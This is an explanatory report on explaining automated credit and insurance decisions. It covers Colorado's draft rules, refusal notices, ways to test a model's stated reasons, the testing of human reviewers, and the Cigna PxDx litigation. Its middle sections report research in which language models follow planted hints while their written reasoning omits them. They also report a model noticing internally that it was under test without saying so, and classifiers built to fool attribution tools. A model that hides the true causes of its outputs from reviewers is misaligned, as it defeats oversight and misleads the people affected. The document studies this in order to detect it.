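Colorado's Act requires a plain-language description of an adverse decision and of the tool's role in it. The August 2026 proposal, Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, added detailed requirements for the reasons:

- The deployer must state the principal reasons accurately and specifically. "Internal standards" is too vague, but "credit score and length of employment" would be acceptable.
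- If a reason is an inference, the notice must identify it as one and give the data behind it. "Unstable income" is an inference, so the lender would have to identify the salary payments that led to it.
- If a reason is a score, the notice must disclose the score.
- If one fact leads to automatic refusal under the deployer's rules, the notice must give that fact.
- If information was missing, the notice must list what the deployer would need in order to decide.

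"Length of employment" still tells an applicant little. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, which summarises a comment the researcher Kerry Thornhill filed with the department in October, gives a better example. If an employer rejects someone because its records show four months of relevant experience and it requires twelve, the applicant can check the record or question how the employer applied the requirement. An applicant who learns only that the employer considered "employment information" can do neither.

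Under the August proposal, a deployer would not comply if it could not explain how its tool influenced a decision or used the person's data, or if it could not accurately explain the principal reasons for the tool's influence. The employment law firm Fisher Phillips concluded that a tool would be unusable for employment decisions in Colorado if its vendor could not produce the principal reasons behind an individual output.

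A language model's vendor can always supply reasons that the model wrote, but these may not reflect how it actually produced the output. The proposal made the deployer mostly responsible for establishing whether they do. It said only that developers "should" include instructions for finding the main factors behind an output, "as appropriate". A developer could protect its trade secrets but would have to meet its duties some other way. A company that built its product on another company's model would have to make a reasonable effort to obtain that model's documentation and pass it on. These requirements don't help if the original developer doesn't know the reasons either.

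Under the proposal, a lender that refused an ordinary loan and sent the notice required by ECOA would not need to send a second description of the decision and its reasons. It would only have to add Colorado's information about the tool and the applicant's rights, and meet Colorado's 30-day deadline. The clause on unexplained influence therefore matters more for decisions without an ECOA notice, as in the proposal's example of a bank that uses a tool to decide whether to send a customer's credit card debt to collections.

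It is not clear whether the rules adopted on 19 November keep that clause. The department warned in its *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* that the proposal might change significantly, and it did revise the test for material influence, so a deployer should check the final text. If the vendor cannot support the reasons it supplies, the safe course is to keep the tool's recommendations out of decisions that Colorado requires the deployer to explain, or have people decide on grounds they can establish without the tool. An inaccurate description of the tool's role would be unlawful even if the final rules dropped the clause.

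According to Crenshaw, the October interim draft also treated a tool's final score or recommendation as personal data that the deployer must hand over on request. Crenshaw objected that people could use disclosed scores to work out how a proprietary model operates. That concern is reasonable for a fraud score, but disclosing a loan recommendation would give the applicant a useful check, because they could compare the model's reasons with the ones in the lender's letter.

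The table shows which kind of explanation each law requires.

| Law | Computation | Procedure | Justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | No formula, but the principles must be those actually applied | Yes, for solely automated decisions | Not directly |
| AI Act, Article 86 | No | The system's role | The main elements of the decision |
| ECOA and Regulation B | No, but the reasons must match the factors actually considered | No | Specific principal reasons |
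| Colorado, August 2026 proposal | In part, since the deployer must explain how the tool used the person's data | The roles of the tool and of any human reviewers | Accurate and specific principal reasons, which an ECOA notice can supply for a loan |

### When the officer's own reasons are enough

When a model's reasoning can't be explained, the usual solution is to have a person make the decision using published or written criteria and give their own reasons. A lender, for example, then has to explain why the loan officer refused the loan, but not why the model recommended refusal. Thornhill's comment likewise distinguishes the factors that produced a system's output from the institution's reasons for acting on it.

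Regulation B's commentary supports this approach, within limits. When a person assesses an application, the reasons must relate to factors the person actually reviewed in the applicant's record. When a credit score is inconclusive and a person then refuses the application, the reasons must come from both the score and the person's assessment. The commentary is about statistical scores, but the same logic probably applies to a language model's recommendation. If the recommendation helped decide the outcome, a letter that gives only the officer's reasons is incomplete.

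The lender therefore has to ask whether the officer would have refused the loan on the stated grounds without the recommendation. In the 9 March case, the answer is yes, because the officer had noted the problem with the car loan before opening the draft and then rejected the model's reason.

The answer can also be yes when the model found the decisive fact. Suppose the officer overlooked the car loan, but the draft mentioned it. The officer then opens the February statement, finds the $180 payment and works out that repayments would exceed the limit. The officer might never have noticed the loan without the draft, but once they know about it, the lending policy requires a refusal whatever the model recommends. The question is whether the checked facts would be enough to support the decision without the recommendation.

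Suppose instead that the applicant has no car loan, so repayments would be 42% of income. The officer reads six months of statements, sees that one salary payment came late, and writes "probably approve". The model's draft then recommends refusal, citing unstable income. The officer goes back to the statements and refuses the loan, giving the late salary as the reason. The salary was late, but the officer already knew that when they leaned towards approval. The only new information was the model's recommendation, so the officer chose a reason to fit it.

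The officer may sincerely believe the reason, so asking them about it later won't show whether it led to the refusal. Comparing the file with those of similar applicants is more useful. If the lender approved 50 similar applicants last month who had also received one salary late, a late salary doesn't explain this refusal. The lender should then have another officer decide the case without seeing the draft. Editing the letter to make the reason more convincing would make it more misleading.

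Clear criteria make this approach much safer. A 45% limit gives the same answer whether the officer reads the draft first or last, provided the figures are right. "Unstable income" is vaguer, so the model could influence the officer's judgement. The lender could reduce that influence by defining the term, for example as at least two missed salaries in six months, though any such definition will sometimes be unfair to people with seasonal work. In Colorado, clear criteria may also help the lender to rebut the presumption that the model influenced the decision, since the interim draft, according to Crenshaw, recognised consistently applied cut-offs as evidence that it did not.

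Even a clear criterion can hide the model's influence if the lender applies it unevenly. Under the lender's plan, officers read every recommended refusal but only some of the recommended approvals. Suppose two applicants each have a car loan that the model overlooks and that would put them over the limit. The model recommends refusing the first because of a late salary and approving the second. An officer reads the first file, finds the car loan and refuses. Nobody reads the second file, and that applicant gets the money. The reason in the refusal letter is true, but the model's recommendation determined which applicant had to meet the limit.

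### A bad refusal notice and a good one

Suppose the lender's software fills in refusal letters from the model's draft, and nobody updates the letter after the officer corrects the reasons. The 9 March applicant might receive this:

| Sentence in the bad notice | What the record shows |
|---|---|
| "Following a full review, we are unable to approve your application." | The officer did review the file, but the sentence gives no reason |
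| "Your income is unstable." | The officer removed this reason because all six salaries had arrived and only one was late |
| "You do not meet our internal lending standards." | The officer applied a specific limit of 45%, which the letter leaves out |
| "Our decision did not involve automated systems." | The officer opened the model's draft twelve minutes before signing |

This letter is worse than a vague one. The applicant may spend weeks collecting payslips to prove a steady income, only for the lender to refuse again because of the car loan. The letter also breaches Regulation B, even though the lender had a good reason for the refusal and its officer recorded that reason properly.

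The good notice uses the officer's reasons:

| Sentence in the good notice | Record that supports it |
|---|---|
| "On 9 March 2027 we refused your application for a loan with repayments of $310 a month." | The application form and the signed decision |
| "The reason is that your total debt repayments would be too high for your income." | The officer's final reasons, and the first view saved before the officer opened the draft |
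| "With this loan, you would repay $1,190 a month out of an income of $2,400 after tax, or about 50%." | The payslips for income; the application, credit report and bank statements for repayments |
| "This includes $180 a month for a car loan." | Page 2 of the February bank statement |
| "We refuse every application in which repayments would exceed 45% of income." | Version 18 of the lending policy, and a check of past decisions to show that the lender follows it |
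| "An automated system read your file and recommended refusal. A loan officer reviewed your documents and made the decision." | The unedited draft, the times of each step, the list of documents consulted, and the officer's changes |
| "If a figure is wrong or you have repaid the car loan, you can send us proof and ask for a person to review the decision." | The written review procedure and the list of trained reviewers who can change a decision |

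The lender must still add the standard ECOA wording and, because it used a credit report, the information that the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires. In Colorado, it must also explain how the applicant can find out about the tool and exercise their rights.

This letter gives more detail than Regulation B requires, which lets the applicant act on the refusal. Repaying the car loan would bring this applicant back within the limit. The lender could also offer a smaller loan with repayments of up to $200 a month, since the limit allows total repayments of 0.45 × $2,400 = $1,080 a month and the applicant's existing debts take $880.

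The sentence about refusing every application over 45% is the hardest to support. The policy document alone can't support it, because the unread approvals may include applicants whose car loans the model missed. Software could recalculate repayments for all 2,000 applications each week, but it would need to find debts in the bank statements as well as the credit reports. Until the lender has checked that the sentence is true, it should write only "Our limit is 45%".

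## Checking whether an explanation reflects what the model did

The lender could explain its 9 March refusal from the officer's reasons alone. It can't do that for the 1,100 approvals a week that no officer reads, or for a refusal that an officer chose only because the draft suggested it. An officer's reasons also don't help a lender that suspects its model is harsher on some applicants. In these three cases, somebody has to find out what influenced the model's output.

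The evidence can come from the model's own written reasoning, scores for how much each part of the input contributed to the output, citations, tests that change one fact in the input, or the model's internal activity. Written reasoning and citations take almost no effort to collect. Tests that change a fact take dozens of extra runs, and reading internal activity requires access to the model itself.

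### The model's own account

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. For the 9 March file, the chain of thought might list an income of $2,400, existing repayments of $700 and new repayments of $310, calculate total repayments as 42% of income, include one late salary payment and end with "refuse".

The written steps often improve the answer, because everything the model has written becomes input for the next token. But they may leave out something that influenced the answer. The model draws on the whole file to compute each token, so a detail on page 3 can make "refuse" more probable without appearing in the steps. Training doesn't reliably correct this, because developers largely reward good answers, and steps that omit a cause can earn the same reward as complete ones.

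Nobody can look up the true cause of an ordinary output and compare it with the written steps, so researchers introduce a cause themselves. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) describes the method, which is to insert a cue that influences the answer and then check whether the written reasoning mentions that influence. If a model answers B without the cue and C with it, the cue probably changed the answer, and an explanation that never mentions it is incomplete.

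Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, they gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. In another, the user suggested an answer. The models often followed the cue and wrote a plausible argument for the resulting answer, and accuracy fell by up to 36 percentage points. Turpin and colleagues read 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, and only one mentioned the bias.

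Developers have since trained *reasoning models* to work through a problem at length before answering. In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested two of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They planted six kinds of hint, including a user's suggestion and an answer that appeared to come from unauthorised access to a system. When the models used a hint, Claude mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was on average longer than reasoning that included it, so a lender shouldn't take length as a sign of completeness.

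In newer studies, the results depend on whether researchers read the reasoning or the final answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) gave hints to 12 reasoning models and found that about 87.5% of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. These figures are approximate and based on keywords, which can also appear in sentences that dismiss the hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced an open-weight model. The reasoning mentioned the hint but the answer didn't in 55.4% of these cases, and neither mentioned it in 11.8%, so the answer disclosed the hint in only about a third.

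This matters for the lender because the reasons in its drafts are part of the answer. If the vendor also supplies the chain of thought, the lender should store it. Some vendors supply only a summary, which may omit the real cause even if the chain of thought included it.

A model that usually acknowledges one kind of hint may rarely acknowledge another. *Lie to Me* cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers with 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2%. A vendor's figure for how often its model mentions a user's suggestion is therefore poor evidence of how often it would mention an applicant's address.

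The research group METR objected in 2025 that many of these tests use hints so simple that a model can follow them without writing anything down. METR argued that the text is much more informative when a task is hard enough that the model needs the written steps. That is a fair point, but it applies to fewer tasks each year. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. An ordinary loan file is not hard for such a model, so the model may not need written steps to assess it.

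A recorded chain of thought is most useful for what it contains. If it lists existing repayments of $700 and the file shows $880, an officer can see that the model missed the car loan. If it treats church donations as a sign of poor budgeting, the lender has found a serious problem. But if it never mentions the donations, the lender can't conclude that they had no effect.

### Scores for each part of the input

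Feature attribution gives each part of the input a score for its contribution to the output. LIME, from 2016, makes many copies of the input with different pieces missing, records how the output changes, and fits a weighted sum to the results. SHAP, from 2017, uses a game theory method for dividing a joint payoff among players. It adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the output.

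Suppose the lender looks at two features of a file, a late salary and a short time in the job, and measures how often two models recommend refusal.

| What the file contains | Model A recommends refusal | Model B recommends refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 20% | 20% |
| Late salary only | 30% | 60% |
| Short employment only | 40% | 70% |
| Both | 70% | 70% |

In model A, the late salary adds 10 percentage points if it is counted first (from 20% to 30%) and 30 if it is counted second (from 40% to 70%). Its SHAP score is the average, 20 points. Short employment adds 20 points if counted first and 40 if counted second, so its score is 30. The two scores add up to 50 points, the full rise from 20% to 70%.

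In model B, the late salary adds 40 points or nothing, and short employment adds 50 or 10, so the averages are again 20 and 30. But if this applicant's salary had arrived on time, model A's refusal rate would fall from 70% to 40%, while model B's would stay at 70%. The applicant therefore can't learn from the scores whether the late salary mattered.

Blair Bilodeau, Natasha Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024) that, for model classes as flexible as neural networks, some attribution methods can do no better than random guessing at some basic questions, such as whether raising a feature slightly would raise the output. The result applies to methods, including SHAP, whose scores add up to the total change in output and whose scores for the sum of two models are the sums of their separate scores. These methods can still give good scores on a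 particular model, but the theorem rules out any general guarantee that they will.

The scores can also be unstable. LIME chooses its altered copies at random, so two runs on one file may rank the features differently. David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola showed in 2018 that tiny changes to an input can produce noticeably different explanations even when the model's output hardly changes. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues built deliberately discriminatory classifiers that fooled both LIME and SHAP. Altered copies often differ from real data, so the classifier could detect them and discriminate only on real data. A lender shouldn't accept a vendor's attribution chart as proof that a model ignores a protected characteristic.

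Applying SHAP to language models adds further difficulties. For 20 tokens, the exact calculation involves 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. A loan file has thousands of tokens, so any practical version has to estimate from a sample. Deleting single tokens also produces broken text, such as "salary arrived days late" with the number missing, and the model's response to that is weak evidence of how it responds to a normal statement. SHAP also needs a number to explain, but the output is a page of prose, so the number used is usually the probability of one token, such as "refuse". If the model has already written five paragraphs of reasoning before that token, SHAP may assign most of the score to those paragraphs instead of the file.

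Scoring whole documents is more practical. The lender's file has an application form, bank statements, proof of income and a credit report, which can be included or left out in only 16 combinations, or 320 runs at 20 runs each. The result would still be hard to interpret, since the model may recommend refusal simply because the bank statements are missing.

If the lender keeps attribution scores, the record should include the method, its settings, the number of runs and the baseline, which is the input used to represent "nothing there". The scores are best used to decide what to test, and the lender shouldn't give them as reasons in a refusal letter.

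### Citations

Systems that cite sources usually use retrieval. Software splits the loan file and the lending policy into passages, gives each one an identifier, and selects those that seem relevant. The model receives these passages and must attach their identifiers to its claims. A program can then check that each identifier exists and that the figures in the claim match those in the passage.

Torres, Cheng and Hu (*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, 2026) built a system of this kind for anti-money-laundering (AML) alerts, which a bank's software raises about suspicious transactions. The model had to include at least one reference in every paragraph and separate supporting evidence from contradicting or missing evidence. A checking program rejected outputs that cited nonexistent items or contained sums that didn't match the evidence. It then sent the errors back to the model for another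 attempt.

A correct citation shows that a source exists and, if somebody has checked, that it supports the claim, but not that the model based its answer on the source. Suppose the applicant's district made the lender's model favour refusal, and the model then generated a sentence about a late salary, correctly citing the March statement. The sentence is true and the program would pass it, but it leaves out the district.

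Torres and colleagues call such references "decorative citations" and tested for them. In the retrieval-only version of their system, 96% of citations pointed to real items in the supplied material. The researchers then removed an important item the model had cited and ran the model again. A faithful system should stop citing the missing item and adjust its reasons or its decision. The retrieval-only version scored only 57% on this test.

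Citations are still good evidence for a justification, because they let the officer confirm the facts. The retrieval log and the stored prompt together show what the model did not receive. If the software never passed on the applicant's letter about last year's missed payments, the lender can state with confidence that the letter can't have influenced the draft. The lender has to be more careful about ruling out the influence of personal characteristics, because a prompt without a field for nationality may still contain a name or a monthly transfer abroad from which the model could infer it.

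### Changing one fact

A counterfactual test changes one fact in the input, keeps everything else the same and runs the model again. It doesn't require seeing inside the model. Bilodeau and colleagues similarly recommend running the model repeatedly to answer a specific question about its behaviour, which can work better than many attribution methods.

Torres and colleagues built their system around such tests. Real alerts are confidential, so they mainly used a public set of 20,000 synthetic alerts and more than 16 million synthetic transactions, modelled on data from the bank Spar Nord. They also used a simulator that plants known laundering patterns. Each system had to recommend dismissing, monitoring or escalating an alert. Where the data had dates, they tested on the latest 20% of alerts.

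They ran two kinds of test. In one, they made a small, plausible edit to the facts, such as removing a link to a risky counterparty, and checked whether the result changed. In the other, they removed a piece of cited evidence. The table compares a language model given only the alert and its transactions, the same approach with retrieval, and the full system, which also ran counterfactual checks.

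| Measure | Model alone | With retrieval | With retrieval and counterfactual checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious alerts that it escalated | 60% | 73% | 75% |
| Escalated alerts that were suspicious | 31% | 49% | 53% |
| Citations that pointed to real items | 62% | 96% | 98% |
| Sentences whose cited evidence contained the stated facts | 54% | 83% | 88% |
| Alerts for which it found a valid edit that changed the result | 28% | 41% | 58% |
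| Score when researchers removed key evidence | 39% | 57% | 76% |
| Rate of numerical inconsistencies | 11% | 6% | 3% |
| Rate of invented policy claims | 14% | 5% | 2% |

Retrieval was the main reason the citations were real, while the counterfactual checks did more than retrieval to connect them with the decision. The full system still scored well below perfect on the removal test, and some of its gain was expected because it ran much the same checks while preparing its output.

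The row on edits needs particular caution. An edit counted as valid if it changed the verdict or risk score of a separate *validator*, such as a set of rules or a small scoring model. Such an edit might not change the language model's result. Torres and colleagues don't name the language models they used, and synthetic alerts may be tidier than real ones. They also planned to make harmless changes, such as reordering equivalent transactions, and measure how often the decision stayed the same, but they give no result. Without that figure, it is hard to know how many of the changes that followed other edits were random variation.

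A lender can include that comparison in its own test. Suppose a borderline applicant has been in the same job for eight months, and the model's draft recommends refusal. The lender wants to know whether the length of employment affected the recommendation. It copies the file and changes the start date on both the application form and the payslips, so that the applicant has been in the job for six years. If it changed only the form, the model might react to the contradiction instead. The six months of bank statements can stay as they are, since they show the same employer in both versions.

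It also makes a control copy, in which it only swaps the order of two payslips. It then runs each version 50 times with the same model version, prompt and settings, alternating between versions so that changes in the vendor's server load affect all three alike. The results might look like this:

| Version of the file | Drafts that recommend refusal | Refusals that mention length of employment |
|---|---|---|
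| Original, eight months in the job | 41 of 50 (82%) | 6 |
| Control, payslips in a different order | 39 of 50 (78%) | 5 |
| Changed, six years in the job | 18 of 50 (36%) | 0 |

The four-point gap between the original and the control is well within what chance would produce. The gap between the original and the changed file is 46 points. Its standard error is

√(0.82 × 0.18 / 50 + 0.36 × 0.64 / 50) = 0.087

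so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 29 to 63 points. For this file, length of employment clearly affects the recommendation.

A single run of each version would have been a poor test. The two drafts would have had a 41% chance of agreeing (0.82 × 0.36 + 0.18 × 0.64), and if they had, the lender might have concluded that employment didn't matter. At temperature zero, all 50 drafts of a version can come out the same. The lender then learns little more from them than from one draft, and it should test more files instead of adding runs.

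The last column of the table is the most worrying because 35 of the 41 refusals in the original version never mention length of employment. If they all cite the late salary instead, they leave out something that made a large difference, since the late salary is also in the changed file, where most drafts recommend approval. An officer who copied these reasons into a letter would give an incomplete account.

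The test has limits. Eighteen drafts still recommend refusal after the change, so something else in the file counts against the applicant. The test can also miss a factor that matters. In model B above, removing the late salary changes nothing because short employment is enough on its own, and only removing both reveals the effect. Finally, the results describe reruns rather than the one draft the officer read, because the lender can't go back and repeat that run with a different file.

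To look for a pattern, the lender can change the same fact in many applications. Suppose it takes 300 applications, changes only the district in the address, and runs the original and changed versions once each. The recommendation stays the same in 270 applications, changes from approval to refusal in 24, and changes from refusal to approval in 6. If the district made no difference, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least as uneven as 24 to 6 would occur in only about one in 700 such tests.

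The lender should store every version of the file, the exact edits, the settings, the number of runs and all the drafts, including those from tests that found nothing. A record of only the tests that made the model look good would be misleading, even if each result in it were true.

### Reading the model's internal activity

A language model turns each token into lists of numbers, called activations, and recalculates them at each layer. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent, which is in principle the most direct way to find out why a model produced an output. For years, the main goal of Anthropic's interpretability team was to understand the whole mechanism by breaking a network into parts that people can interpret.

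The team has shifted its focus to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on 3 December. It has found a complete account of a model's mechanisms difficult to produce, but is having more success translating internal activity into text. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar move by Google DeepMind's team a year earlier, away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

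One of Lindsey's reasons is that written reasoning is becoming a weaker source of evidence. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and according to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra's written steps give a monitor less information than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic already monitors deployed models partly with tools that read their internal activity, but the team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

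*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one way of turning activations into text. The method starts with two copies of the model. One learns to describe an activation in writing, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the better the pair scores. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions helped reveal cases in which the model represented that it was being tested but didn't write this down.

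The scoring rewards accurate rebuilding but, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out, doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being readable or faithful. A description can therefore be useful and still contain something false, and the researchers checked their findings with independent methods. Another tool, the Jacobian lens, reads out concepts that a model represents in its middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present an improved version that discards noisy data and filters out spurious words. They ask readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments that a colleague shares at a lab meeting, so the results fall well short of evidence a lender could put before a court.

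Even when a tool correctly finds a concept in a model's activations, the concept may not have affected the output. A model reading a bank statement that lists a religious donation can be expected to represent the concept "religious donation", whether or not it influences the recommendation. To find out whether it does, a researcher has to weaken or replace the concept in the activations and see whether the output changes, which is a counterfactual test carried out inside the model.

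Most lenders can't do any of this, because they reach the model through a vendor's service and never see its activations. A lender that runs an open model has more options. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released trained versions of their tool for several popular open models, but the lender would need specialist staff to use them. For a question about one fact in one file, changing the file is cheaper and easier to explain. Internal readings are more useful for investigating a serious incident. Anthropic's team does this work on its own models, and a lender could ask for similar help in its contract with its provider.

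### What the lender can truthfully say

The statements in the table refer to the borderline applicant with eight months in the job, unless they mention another test.

| Method | A statement the evidence supports | A statement it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | "The model's written reasoning cited a late salary." | "The model recommended refusal because of the late salary." |
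| Feature attribution | "With this method and baseline, short employment received a higher score than the late salary." | "Short employment was the main reason", or "the late salary made no difference" |
| Citation | "The March statement shows a late salary, and the model received that statement." | "The March statement led the model to recommend refusal." |
| Retrieval log and stored prompt | "The model did not receive the applicant's letter." | "The model could not have inferred the applicant's nationality." |
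| Counterfactual test on one file | "In 50 runs of each version, changing eight months of employment to six years cut refusals from 82% to 36%." | "Length of employment was the only reason for the original draft." |
| Counterfactual test on many files | "Changing only the district moved 24 of 300 recommendations towards refusal and 6 towards approval." | "The district decided this applicant's case." |
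| Internal activity | "A tool found signs that the model represented this concept while it read the file." | "We know how the model reached its recommendation." |

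## Testing whether the review works

The tests so far examine the lender's model, but the lender also has to test its officers. Its staffing plan assumes that they catch 70% of the errors in the drafts they read, and nobody there has measured the actual rate.

### Design and operation

Auditors distinguish between how well a control is designed and how well it operates. A control is well designed if it would catch the relevant errors when competent people with enough authority follow it as written. It operates effectively if such people actually follow it that way. These definitions come from the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, a standard for auditing companies' controls over financial reporting. The PCAOB is the US body that oversees the auditors of public companies. Its standard doesn't cover loan reviews, but the distinction is just as useful for them.

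Suppose the lender's procedure gives officers only the model's summary of each file. Even a perfect officer could not find a letter that the summary left out, so the design is bad. If the procedure tells officers to open the bank statements but they skip this step on busy afternoons, the design may be fine but the control isn't operating. The lender would fix the first problem by rewriting the procedure and the second by giving officers more time or fewer files.

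A small experiment can show whether officers miss errors because of the written procedure or because of their working conditions. Suppose an experienced officer follows the procedure on 20 drafts, each with a known error, without a time limit and finds 19 of the errors. Other officers review the same drafts during their ordinary work and find 14. The procedure can evidently catch nearly all of these errors, so the lender should look at working conditions before rewriting the procedure.

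A signed review form shows only that somebody signed it, not that the review is well designed or operates effectively. The PCAOB ranks tests of controls by the strength of the evidence they usually give. From weakest to strongest, the tests are asking staff, watching them work, inspecting documents, and performing the control again. Reviewing a few dozen files a second time therefore gives stronger evidence than collecting a large number of signed forms.

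### Seeded errors

Seeded errors measure the detection rate directly, because the lender knows in advance which drafts are wrong. Suppose it plants 50 errors over five weeks and officers catch 35. The measured detection rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 56% to 81%. At rates in that range, officers who read every draft could miss between 15 and 35 of the 80 wrong drafts each week.

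Narrowing the margin to about 5 percentage points either way would take roughly 320 seeded errors. Measuring individual officers is even harder, because one who catches seven of ten seeded errors could have a true detection rate anywhere between 40% and 89%. The lender should therefore not base anyone's bonus on such a result.

The seeded errors must also resemble the real ones. Say that 30 of the 50 were wrong figures, of which officers caught 28, and 20 were omissions, of which they caught 7. If three quarters of the model's real errors are omissions, the detection rate for real errors is

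0.25 × 28/30 + 0.75 × 7/20 = 50%

and the measured 70% is far too high.

The best source of seeded errors is the model's own past mistakes. Staff can recreate one that an officer found, such as the missed car loan, in another file. They have to carry the error through the whole draft, so that the repayment total and the recommendation agree with it. Otherwise the officer may notice an inconsistency that the real error wouldn't have caused. This method can't cover a type of error that nobody at the lender has noticed yet.

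Airport security offers a precedent. Screeners very rarely see a bomb in the X-ray images they check, so many airports use threat image projection, software that adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. Many countries require such a system, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). Airports use it to improve detection and to identify screeners who miss too much. But the projected images sometimes look unrealistic, which could make the system less effective. A screener might learn to recognise the fakes without getting any better at finding bombs. Similarly, if seeded drafts always contained round numbers, a loan officer could learn to recognise those drafts without getting any better at finding errors in real ones.

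An error planted in a live loan file to test the review could cost the applicant the loan. It is safer to plant errors in copies of closed applications, with names and account numbers changed, and to give the copies to officers who didn't handle the originals. The lender keeps a list of these test files that officers can't see, and its software blocks every letter and payment for a file on the list. Each evening, somebody checks that the number of test files removed matches the number inserted. The audit trail should also mark test files as tests, or they will distort the lender's refusal figures.

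If the lender plants errors in drafts for live applicants instead, its software has to hold each decision until an officer has seen the correct draft and decided again. This delays applicants, and an officer who has just accepted the error may still be influenced by it when reviewing the file again.

### Override rate

The override rate is easy to collect, and a very low one is strong evidence that a review is failing. Suppose that 4% of the lender's 2,000 weekly drafts are wrong, or 80 drafts, but officers change only 0.3%, or 6. Even if all six changes corrected real errors, officers caught only 7.5% of the wrong drafts. The lender needs an independent estimate of the 4%, because officers who miss most errors can't supply one.

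A high override rate is weak evidence that the review works. Officers who change 80 drafts a week may have corrected 20 wrong ones and altered 60 that were right. The rate also depends on how often the model is wrong. If officers catch 70% of errors and the lender switches to a model that is wrong in 1% of drafts instead of 4%, correct overrides fall from 2.8% of drafts to 0.7%. The rate could fall just as far because officers had stopped reading the drafts. The lender can distinguish these two causes by seeding drafts with known errors and measuring the share that officers catch.

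The lender should count changes to wording, reasons and decisions separately. A count of changed decisions alone would miss corrections like the one on 9 March, which changed only the reasons.

If a manager responds to an override rate of 0.3% by setting a target of 4%, officers will probably meet it with trivial edits, and the lender could then no longer use the rate to judge its review. The target would cause problems even if 4% of drafts were wrong on average. An officer who reads 400 drafts a week would have to override 16, but the number of wrong drafts would vary between 8 and 24 in most weeks. The officer would have to change sound drafts to meet the target in a week with 8 wrong ones, and could stop looking after the sixteenth in a week with 24.

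### Time per file

Review time, like a log of clicks, is better evidence that a review was careless than that it was careful. For example, an officer who signs after 20 seconds has not read six months of bank statements.

Average review time can hide rushed reviews. An officer who leaves two files open for 50 minutes each and signs 18 others after one minute each averages 5.9 minutes per file, close to the six minutes in the lender's plan. The share of files signed in less than a plausible minimum time is a better measure.

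Managers can also turn a time measure into a speed target. In early 2022, dashboards at the health insurer Cigna listed a handling time of four minutes for deciding whether to approve a treatment in advance, according to a news story reposted by PNHP, a US doctors' organisation. Company doctors reportedly complained that they could not do the cases well in that time.

### The Cigna case

A better-known dispute over review time also concerns Cigna, but involves PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), a much simpler system than a language model. The software compares the code for a test or treatment with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considers it necessary. If they don't match, the claim goes to a company doctor, who can deny payment.

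In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022. According to internal documents, they spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Former employees said that doctors signed the denials in batches without seeing patients' records, and one former doctor said that fifty claims took ten seconds. Cigna also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had cleared.

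Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that PxDx let doctors reject claims without examining them. On its website, Cigna describes PxDx as simple sorting technology without algorithms or AI. The company uses it for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, after the patient has received them, and automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks this way. The 94% is consistent with the 1.2 seconds because doctors see only the claims the software has not paid.

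Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said its doctors could approve a denial after reviewing the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary.

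The main ruling so far is the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The court dismissed the patients' claim for benefits because they had not identified terms in their health plans that entitled them to payment. It let three of the six patients pursue a claim that Cigna had breached its duty to follow the plans. The patients said the plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. The court held that this language did not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The court considered only whether the patients' allegations, if true, would support a claim, so it has not found that Cigna's doctors worked this way.

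One of the three remaining patients left the suit in August 2026 under the *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026). Later that month, the two sides' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposed a deadline of 29 October for the other two to ask to represent a larger class of patients. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar suit is under way in Connecticut. Cigna won a separate case, but Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* reports that the judge ruled for Cigna largely because the plaintiff had left the plan and sued too late. He had also conceded that PxDx had not been used on his claims.

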